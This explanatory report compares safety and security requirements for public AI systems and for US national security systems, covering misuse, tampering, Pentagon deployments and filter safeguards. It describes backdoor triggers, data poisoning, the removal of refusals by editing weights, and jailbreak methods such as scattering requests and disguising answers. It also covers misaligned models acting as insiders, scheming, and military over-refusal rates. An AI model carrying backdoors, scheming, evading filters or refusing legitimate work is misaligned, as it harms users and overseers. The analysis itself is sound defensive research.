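# AI safety and security requirements in public and national security systems

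## Public and national security uses of AI

A large language model is an AI system that writes text and computer code in reply to typed requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to almost anyone with an account, and also supply versions to governments, including for military networks that carry secret documents. A public system is an AI system that anyone, or any paying customer, can use without government vetting. A national security system is a government system for intelligence, military or classified work that is subject to special security rules.

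Some of the same AI products are used in both public and national security settings. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the US Defense Department runs commercial frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, on both classified systems and unclassified tools. Suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between settings, but a model that helps with homework on one network may be nearly identical to one that helps with intelligence reports on another.

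### One request in two places

Someone might paste a few hundred lines of network software into a chat window and ask an AI model to list the security holes in it.

On a public chat service, that person could be the programmer who wrote the code, a student, or someone planning to break into the company that uses it. The developer can identify them only by an email address and perhaps a payment card. The request goes to servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer has safeguards to stop or detect misuse: it trains the model to refuse some requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts. Because the developer hosts the service, the prompt, the answer and the log all pass through its systems. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* tells companies hoping to sell to the Pentagon that a provider may hold customer data in its logs even if it never trains a model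 on them.

Users of such a service cannot change the model, because the developer of a closed commercial model does not release its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. The worst plausible failure here is that the model finds a real security vulnerability, the person who asked uses it to break in, and other users do the same elsewhere.

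On a classified network, the person sending requests to a model is an analyst with a security clearance, a named login and an employer who can discipline her. The code involved might run a communications link that troops depend on. Access to the logs depends on the contract and on where the model runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, with cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop", so a few company employees can presumably see something of how the department uses the model.

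OpenAI wrote that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the layer of protective measures around the model, and that it does not supply a version without guardrails. The government has more control over open source models, because it can hold the weights and alter the model itself. A Pentagon official has said that the department wants both open source and proprietary models on its classified networks.

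The worst plausible failure on a classified network could occur without a malicious user, if someone had altered the model in advance. The model might list nine vulnerabilities and omit a tenth that a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting. The answer would look competent, so the analyst would have no reason to doubt it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives similar hypothetical examples: a model that leads intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, a coding assistant that inserts subtle flaws into critical infrastructure, and an autonomous weapon that does not engage any target showing a particular visual marker.

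Two systems built on similar models can also differ greatly in what they can do and what can go wrong, because a system includes everything around the model. One US official told Vincent, on condition of anonymity, that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate. The official blamed missing connections more than the models. GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, offered no programming interface and no access to the official's inbox, and it did not let the official build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps.

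### Misuse, tampering and integrity

The would-be burglar in the public case is committing misuse, which is a person's use of a working system to cause harm or break the law. The foreign service in the classified case has committed tampering, which is an unauthorised or secret change to a model, its training data or the software that runs it. Integrity is freedom from tampering. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements. For the public service, assurance might rest on the results of tests in which people tried to persuade the model to help an attacker, while for the classified one it would also have to cover where the model came from and who could have altered it on the way.

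Integrity is an old idea in information security, where it is grouped with confidentiality and availability. The U.S. Code defines all three in its *Definitions* for federal information security, and Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI.

| Property | Meaning in US law | Example of a failure in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure | A thief copies a model's weights |
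| Integrity | Guarding against improper modification or destruction of information | An attacker plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Availability | Ensuring timely and reliable access to information and its use | An attacker floods a data centre with traffic and users lose the service |

The legal definition of integrity fits an ordinary file better than it fits a model. Comparing an edited file with a trusted copy reveals the edit. But a model learns its behaviour from training data, so an attacker who gets harmful examples into that data can plant a backdoor without altering the finished weights. The copy on the classified network can then match the developer's original exactly and still contain the backdoor, because the original contained it. Banerjee and Aarne draw this contrast with conventional software, where security tools can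 flag a changed line of code. Their definition of AI integrity therefore covers the training data and infrastructure as well as the weights.

They also argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Companies work on availability without prompting because outages cost them revenue, and the theft of weights already has a threat model and a defensive framework from the research organisation RAND. The argument is plausible, but it rests on their reading of the field, not on any measure of spending or effort.

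Misuse does not fit easily into this scheme. When the burglar gets his list of security holes, the model's weights are still secret, nobody has modified anything, and the service is running normally. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe protection of the system, whereas misuse calls for protecting other people from what the system can do. The federal statute's definition of a security "incident" can cover misuse, because it includes any violation of law, security policy or acceptable use policy as well as threats to the three properties. Under that definition, an official who used an intact model on an agency network to break the law would have caused an incident.

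### Safety and security

Much of the literature discusses these problems as "AI safety" and "AI security", but authors disagree about the boundary between them. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

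A safeguard against accidental errors can be useless against an attacker who knows how it works, even though the damage may look identical. In computer networking, for example, suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether noise has garbled anything. Eve can defeat this check by rewriting the message and attaching a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a key she shares only with Bob.

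The same holds for the analyst's incomplete list. If the model missed the tenth hole because its training data contained few examples of that kind of flaw, Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem. If somebody deliberately caused the omission, it is a security problem, but the analyst cannot tell from the list which kind of problem it is.

Other authors define safety and security differently. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Lin and colleagues note, treats malicious use as a safety matter and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Some researchers also include resistance to deliberately misleading inputs under safety. The disagreement matters most for misuse. Lin and colleagues class it as a security matter when a user tricks a chatbot into bypassing its filters. Their account is harder to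 apply when a user asks for help with an attack and gets it without any trick. The hostile intent points to security, but their definition of security concerns attacks on the AI system, and the user has not attacked it. The terms "misuse" and "tampering" are easier to apply because each describes what a person did and to what.

### What counts as a national security system

In the United States the category has a statutory definition. A national security system is an information system that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on the agency's behalf, where the system's function, operation or use:

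- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies as a national security system, whatever it does, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. The definition's mention of contractors matters for AI because much of it runs on private companies' computers.

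Congress made one exclusion, for routine administrative and business applications, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, which do not count as critical to a mission. The exclusion applies only to that last item on the list, so a payroll database that always runs under the procedures for classified information is still a national security system. A parallel provision in the law on federal information technology, the U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), has the same list and exclusion, but it covers only systems that the federal government operates and has no separate test for classified information.

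Neither definition depends on which model is used. A benefits office whose staff use a commercial chatbot to draft letters to claimants is outside the category, even if an intelligence agency uses the same model in a system that falls within it. The benefits office could still do serious harm, for instance by wrongly telling people that they do not qualify, and it must follow separate rules, which the White House budget office (OMB) set out in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum directs agencies to improve public services while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Agencies must publicly report their risk determinations for "high-impact" AI, and must justify any waiver from the minimum practices, according to the National Law Review.

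Those rules do not cover national security systems. The legal analysis *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* points out that M-25-21 explicitly excludes AI in these systems. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, exempts AI that an agency buys as a component of one. Similarly, the statute has the Secretary of Homeland Security administer information security across federal agencies, except for national security systems.

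Military use does not settle the question either. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Defense Department's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and mentions filling out travel forms as one use. Filling out travel forms looks like the routine administration that Congress excluded, but planning an operation might not.

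### The scale of military use

In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and lists networks up to the level for top secret data. The agreements do not mean that the companies' systems are already running on those networks. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, the department did not respond to a request for more information, and it was unclear which of the eight already had authorisation to operate there.

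The agreements were still a sharp change. Of the four companies the department had first selected for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had its models in classified work at the time, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. After a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use, the department began replacing Anthropic's models. By September 2026, the replacement was about 90 per cent complete, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

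The large user numbers that accompany these announcements are for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a potential user base of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. According to the May release, over 1.3 million people had used it. The Department of War (2026) put the total above 1.6 million in a six-month update, and Edwards (2026) reported 1.7 million in early July. In late September, Graham (2026) attributed the newest and highest figure, more than 2 million users in one week, to a top department official.

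Some of these claims should be treated with caution. In June Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Only about 1.6 million had ever used the platform, so nearly everyone who had tried it would have to be a daily user, which is hard to believe. The May release also says the platform cut many tasks "from months to days" but doesn't name any of them. Edwards writes that GenAI.mil already hosts models at classified levels, but the official she quotes described this as a future step, and Vincent reported at the end of August that the newly added models were cleared only for sensitive unclassified data.

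The May release has no count of users on the classified networks, so the evidence there is about kinds of use. Michael said that military users of Maven, a Palantir system that had relied on Anthropic's models, now work with ChatGPT and Grok. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, expected much of the benefit to come from paperwork, such as rigid forms and talking points. The commander of Army Cyber Command said in October that the command was building a workforce of AI agents to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said a human stays in the loop on all of that work for now, while the command decides task by task what the agents may do alone.

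## Why requirements might differ between the two settings

The case for holding public and national security systems to different requirements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The users of a public system are numerous, and nobody has vetted them. The users of a classified system are few, and the government has vetted them and logs what they do.
2. A foreign state has more to gain from corrupting a government system than from corrupting a public one.
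3. Safeguards have a cost, because they refuse some legitimate work, and that cost is higher in defence work.
4. Therefore public systems should give more weight to preventing misuse, and national security systems should give more weight to integrity.

The requirements for the two settings differ in emphasis, but a public chatbot still needs protection from tampering, and a classified system still needs some protection from its own users.

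### Expected loss

One way to make the argument precise is to estimate the loss that each system is likely to cause in a year:

expected loss = Σ (n × p × h) + (r × c)

The symbol Σ means that the first bracket is summed over each kind of attacker, such as malicious users or foreign intelligence services. For each kind, n is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. The second bracket is the loss from wrongful refusals, where r is the number of legitimate requests that the system refuses in a year and c is the average loss per refusal.

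The part about attackers simplifies a model from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In their example, a developer wants to show that misuse of its AI assistant stays below a chosen level of risk. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

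where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how likely attackers are to spend that long. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, which leaves the risk that the assistant adds.

In this model, safeguards increase the time an attack takes. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted AI model would need 60 days to reach a given chance of success, and evading refusals and filters takes another 30. The attacker then needs 90 days for the same chance, and fewer people are willing to spend that long. To find out how long evasion takes, the developer pays a red team (people who try to make the system fail) and times them.

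Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. For instance, it treats attempts as independent and assumes a fixed number of them each year. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose them to err on the side of caution. The model assumes attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it doesn't cover foreign intelligence services. It also has no term for the harm of refusing legitimate work. The formula above includes both, so its results are rougher.

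### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose a public system has 100 million users, one in a million of them is malicious, and each malicious user makes one attempt a year with a 1 per cent chance of success. That gives 100 attempts and one expected success a year. A classified system with 10,000 cleared users and the same rates would have 0.01 expected attempts and 0.0001 expected successes a year, or an average of one success every 10,000 years.

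If each successful misuse does the same harm in both settings, misuse of the public system is a problem 10,000 times as large. Insider misuse becomes the larger problem if one success by an insider does more than 10,000 times the harm of one success by a member of the public. That ratio is hard to reach if the member of the public is helping to cause mass casualties, and much easier to reach if he is running an email scam while the insider exposes a country's agents or war plans.

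Foreign intelligence services may attack these systems too. If one makes a serious attempt each year to tamper with each system, again with a 1 per cent chance of success, that adds 0.01 expected successes a year to each. Misuse is still 100 times as frequent as tampering on the public system, but tampering is now 100 times as frequent as misuse on the classified system. If all successes do equal harm, the argument's conclusion follows.

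It follows from invented inputs, though, and the result is sensitive to them.

### Whether cleared users are few and trustworthy

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who specialised in Soviet counterintelligence. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003), which examined how he had escaped detection, dates his first espionage to November 1979, three years after he joined the bureau. He continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire. The charges against him included betraying the identities of dozens of people who were spying or informing for the United States, at least three of whom were executed (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

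Hanssen's case is a reason to doubt logging as well as vetting. According to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*, the inspector general found that he received little supervision and that the bureau had few checks to deter him or track the secret documents he was taking. Investigators looking for a spy were reluctant to suspect one of their own. A modern network can record every prompt an analyst types, far more than the FBI recorded about Hanssen's paper files, but the record helps only if somebody reads it and is willing to suspect a colleague. If an official misuses a model on the government's behalf, the colleague reading the log may approve of the misuse.

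*Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences against their country since 1947, or about three a year. If an average of 3 million people held clearances over that period, a round figure assumed here, the rate was roughly one new offender a year for every million cleared people. The count includes only offenders who were discovered. The annual rate also understates how many spies are active at once, because a spy can operate for years. If the typical spy lasted ten years, about ten in every million cleared people would be active at any time.

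The assumed success rate looks too low for insiders as well. A member of the public has to get past refusals, filters and account bans, while an insider starts with authorised access to the system and to the secrets on it. Changing these inputs changes the worked example a good deal:

| Illustrative case | Users | Malicious users per million | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Harm ratio at which the ranking reverses |
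|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system | 100 million | 1 | 1% | 1 | – |
| Classified, same rates | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Classified, more users | 1 million | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Classified, more capable and more numerous insiders | 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 20 |

A classified system could eventually have a million users. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes a Pentagon push to integrate AI across its whole workforce, including on classified networks. The unclassified GenAI.mil has already passed a million users. The figure of 10,000 users for a classified system is a guess.

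In every row, the public system still has more expected successes, so the premise holds as a claim about frequency. It does not show that misuse by cleared users is negligible. With the inputs in the last row, an insider needs to do only 20 times the harm of an outsider to be the bigger problem, and Hanssen plausibly did more than that.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend, could act as an insider against the government from within its network. Security clearances for the model's users would not address this risk. The paper proposes treating such a model somewhat like a cleared employee, with continuous monitoring, a list of behaviours that disqualify it from access, and a procedure for revoking its authority. Whether current models pose much of this risk is disputed.

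### What a state gains by tampering

Banerjee and Aarne judge foreign states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, because states have strategic motives, large budgets and a record of attacking industrial control systems. They think criminals who want money have less reason to tamper with AI systems, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. If they are right, those most interested in tampering want military advantage, which makes government systems the obvious target.

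A state that is caught attacking an AI system risks retaliation and diplomatic damage. It also has a limited stock of unpublished software vulnerabilities and may not want to use one up on a low-value target. A state with those constraints will choose its targets carefully, and a system that shapes intelligence assessments is worth more to it than one that helps students with homework.

There is some historical support for this premise. In an earlier essay, Banerjee describes two sabotage operations against government programmes. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and the Stuxnet malware destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Neither operation involved AI, and Banerjee says he knows of few other public examples, though he adds that the most successful sabotage may never become public. Support for the premise therefore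 comes mostly from inference about motive.

The premise also compares two targets that may not be separate. Many government programmers use the same coding tools as everyone else, so a state that corrupted a popular public tool could reach government software without touching a classified network. Banerjee is sceptical of the broadest version of this attack, because he thinks testing before release would quite plausibly expose a backdoor that activates in every American codebase. A backdoor triggered by a single obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase.

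An attacker limited to narrow triggers would presumably save them for the most valuable targets, which again supports the premise. But the attacker would still plant them in the public product. Even when a state has more to gain from corrupting a government system, its best route may be to attack a company that sells to the public. In that case, protecting the model's integrity only where it is used for classified work would be too late.

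### What wrongful refusals cost

The claim about refusals is that safeguards refuse legitimate defence work and that such a refusal does more harm than a refusal in other settings. Researchers have mostly tested the first part, and the refusal rates they found range from almost zero to almost 100%.

The highest refusal rates come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might ask, and the researchers tested 31 public models on them. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent of the questions, while DeepSeek R1, the most willing public model, answered 66.7 per cent. The veterans were told to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe, so these rates apply to hard cases rather than everyday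 use. The researchers conclude that the military needs specialised models, and they work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation, and found that outright refusals were rare. A typical question asks what limits an attack that would kill civilians, and offers three answers. This test is less likely to set off safeguards than one that asks how to carry out an ambush, because the models only have to pick the correct rule from a list and the researchers had screened the questions for violent content.

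In *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 per cent. Claude refused least of the three, and its answers also complied best with legal limits on force, scoring 92.0 per cent. If this pattern holds generally, models that refuse more do not give defence users advice that complies better with the law.

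None of these studies quantifies the harm caused by a refusal. Johns and colleagues come nearest, observing that the few refusals they saw tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. A refusal could have serious consequences for a soldier who needs such an answer quickly. But GenAI.mil users also fill out travel forms, where a refusal wastes a few minutes, and a hospital toxicologist using a public chatbot may have an urgent and legitimate question about a poison. The premise is therefore plausible for some defence tasks but not true of defence work in general.

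Combining this premise with the small number of cleared users raises a further problem, because having fewer users reduces both the harm that filters prevent and the number of requests they wrongly refuse. Having hardly any malicious users is therefore not enough to show that a classified system can safely drop its filters. Suppose that, in the worked example, a filter cuts the success rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and wrongly refuses one request per user each year. On the public system, it prevents one success and wrongly refuses 100 million requests. On the classified system, it prevents 0.0001 successes and wrongly refuses 10,000 requests, which is again 100 million refusals for each success prevented.

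The harm a filter prevents and the harm its refusals cause both grow in proportion to the number of users, so having fewer users on a classified network is not in itself a reason to loosen its filters. Anyone arguing for looser filters has to show that a smaller share of the network's users is malicious, that the filter stops a smaller share of malicious users, or that each refusal does more harm, and then weigh that against the greater harm an insider can do. The number of users matters only for fixed costs. For example, a developer might reasonably hesitate to commission months of red-teaming for a system with 10,000 users.

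### Whether the two aims compete

Under this argument, each system should give more weight to either misuse prevention or integrity, as if the two aims competed for the same resources. To some extent they do, because staff time and testing are scarce, but in other respects each depends on the other.

Tampering can remove safeguards. Banerjee describes a backdoor password that gives whoever types it a version of the model that refuses nothing, at which point, he writes, "all the misuse threat models kick in". FitzGerald and colleagues show that a model can lose many of its refusals with little loss of capability. They took a military model that answered 3.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and altered the weights to suppress the difference. The model then answered 69.5 per cent, while its performance on other military tasks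 fell by an average of 2 per cent. They worked openly on their own company's model, but an intruder able to alter the weights of someone else's model could do the same in secret.

A public developer's case against misuse therefore depends on integrity, even if the developer gives it little weight. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues argue that the safeguards will stay in place because nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. They dismiss data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) because they think no one capable of it would want to help novices make pathogens. That may be right about novices, but it does not cover the attacker in Banerjee's example, who keeps the password for himself.

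Misuse prevention on the public system can also affect the security of the government's system. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give moderately skilled groups hacking abilities that once required a state's resources. If a public model helps these groups break into AI companies, weak misuse prevention on the public system leads to more attempts to tamper with the model the government uses. In the formula, a change to p for the public system increases n for the government's system.

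The remaining conclusion is about where extra effort does the most good once both systems have a reasonable minimum of both protections. It is weaker than the original conclusion and much easier to defend.

### The objection that national security framing lowers standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that appeals to national security have led governments to accept a level of risk from AI that safety engineers would reject in any other critical system. Khlaaf and Myers West are both at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

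Khlaaf and Myers West begin by distinguishing a risk tolerance, how much risk a society will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. From the 1960s, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped establish how to set such thresholds for nuclear power. He recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an arms race doesn't justify skipping this process, since Starr developed it during one with the Soviet Union.

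AI has no agreed safety thresholds. Some critics argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have therefore set their own, and have justified fast deployment by the need to stay ahead of China. They also accuse these groups of using the terms of safety engineering without its substance. An engineer's safety case shows that a particular system, in a particular setting, meets a threshold that was already set. A general test of a model's capabilities cannot show this, just as one inspection could not certify every type of vehicle.

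Engineers use Safety Integrity Levels to set reliability standards for safety functions ("integrity" here means reliability, not freedom from tampering). At the highest level, a safety function may fail between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the lowest, between 1 and 10 per cent. Claude scored 92.0 per cent for legal compliance on *WARBENCH*. If the remaining 8.0 per cent is treated as a failure rate, it would fall in the lowest band. The comparison is loose, since a benchmark question is not a demand on a safety system, but the gap between that rate and the highest level is large.

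Later events have strengthened the objection. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In a speech on the same policy, he listed barriers that the department was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. They included test and evaluation and the authority to operate, which is the formal permission to run a system on a government network. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* interprets the memo as measuring success by the speed of adoption and leaving out reliability. Inkstick is a hostile critic, but Hegseth did say that "AI deployment velocity metrics" would become the department's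 new benchmarks.

The expected-loss formula is open to the same abuse. Hegseth's comparison has the same form, with the loss from delay in place of the loss from refusals. Nobody has measured the loss from delay, so an official who wants to drop a safeguard can always suppose that it is large enough to justify doing so. The formula also counts only losses from attackers and refusals. It leaves out errors that occur without misuse or tampering, such as a model misidentifying a target, which are the kind of failure Khlaaf and Myers West care about most.

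Different requirements need not be lower ones. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety depends on context and that no one can assess it in general, so their position allows requirements to vary with the setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise defines a misuse safety case as an argument about a model deployed in a particular context. If a failure in a classified system would do more harm, its chance of failure must be lower to keep the expected harm the same, which requires more evidence before deployment.

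Some proposals would add requirements for defence AI. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) would have the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security require evidence that a custom-built model is unlikely to be misaligned and unlikely to cause harm if it is. A developer whose model showed more scheming, or covert pursuit of its own goals, than the contract allowed would not get the follow-on production contract. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) bases precautions on what a system can access and what it has permission to do. Under this approach, an agent that can change a military network needs stricter limits than a program that summarises documents, even if both are classified.

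Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not accept all of this. They regard claims about a model's hidden intentions as speculative, and a limit on scheming is a limit on such intentions. The reply also works only if someone other than the developer or the office that wants the system sets the acceptable level of risk before the bargaining starts. Clymer and colleagues do set a threshold first, but in their example it is the developer's own.

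The other weakness is timing. A department can remove a model's refusals in days, but Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe all the methods for showing that nobody has tampered with the model as significantly underdeveloped. A department that relaxes the requirement for refusals now, on the promise of proving the model's integrity later, runs a higher risk in the meantime, and the objection applies to it in full.

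## Preventing misuse of public systems

Developers of public AI systems use several safeguards in sequence, so that a later one may stop a harmful request that got past the earlier ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies on severe risks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All twelve companies promise safeguards against misuse of the models they release. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

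A company can rewrite its policy, and Anthropic has replaced the version that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used for the comparison. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer defines its own thresholds. The policies mostly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and METR's list of the threats they cover does not include ordinary fraud.

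### From login to account review

Clymer and colleagues gave the hypothetical developer in their safety case safeguards that they expect leading AI companies to use. These safeguards apply to a request in roughly the following order.

To open an account, a user must first verify their identity with the hypothetical developer through an official sign-in service. This stops few people at sign-up, since someone planning a crime can have valid papers. It is more useful after the developer bans someone, because that person cannot easily open another account. The check misses anyone who uses somebody else's account, and a service that asks only for an email address loses most of the benefit.

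An input filter, usually a smaller AI model, scores each request for likely harm and blocks it if the score is too high. It catches openly harmful requests and many known tricks. It can miss a request that the user has broken into harmless-looking pieces for the main model to reassemble.

A request that gets through reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training stops many people who simply ask, but it works poorly against jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that get around the safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject, because it can help someone through a long process such as making a weapon, where one answer would be of little use.

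An output filter scores the answer while the model is writing it and stops the response if it looks harmful. The dangerous content normally has to appear in the answer no matter how the user phrased the question, so this filter catches much of what the input filter misses. It can fail when the user has persuaded the model to disguise the answer.

Finally, the hypothetical developer reviews accounts. It suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then issues a warning, then bans the account, and its staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer looks at behaviour over time only at this stage, so it can catch a user who fails fifty times before succeeding, but it is too late to stop someone who succeeds on the first try and leaves. Some developers also use what they learn about an account to adjust the earlier stages. OpenAI says it has trained its GPT-6 Astra model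 to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the input and output filters stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. The researchers ran a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise against different combinations of safeguards. An attack counted as a success if the answer had at least half the harmful detail that an unrestricted model would give. About 16 per cent of prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and about 14 per cent against a model with it. Adding an input filter cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low because the testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards.

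### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The filters in that test were Anthropic's own. They take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples from the list. They translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained the filters on the result. They can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating more examples.

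Anthropic had 183 active red-teamers test a prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one, and none of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

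In an automated test, a more practical version of the filters, focused on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

Human attackers did better in a public demonstration that Anthropic opened in February 2025, where 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past its filters on questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the work, reports that the system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real service because an automatic grader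 showed participants how close they were and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it found a weakness.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. The paper reports that attackers had beaten the old filters by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new "exchange" filter therefore scores the answer together with the question. Disguising answers can also make the model less accurate. Two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 reduced its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

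The exchange filter cost half as much again to run as the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheap first check called a linear probe, which computes

score = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of numbers from inside the main model as it generates text, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The main model already computes ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one mid-sized open model, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), whereas a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a separate filter. For that traffic, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter.

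In the table, a serious break is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
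| Two-stage exchange filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

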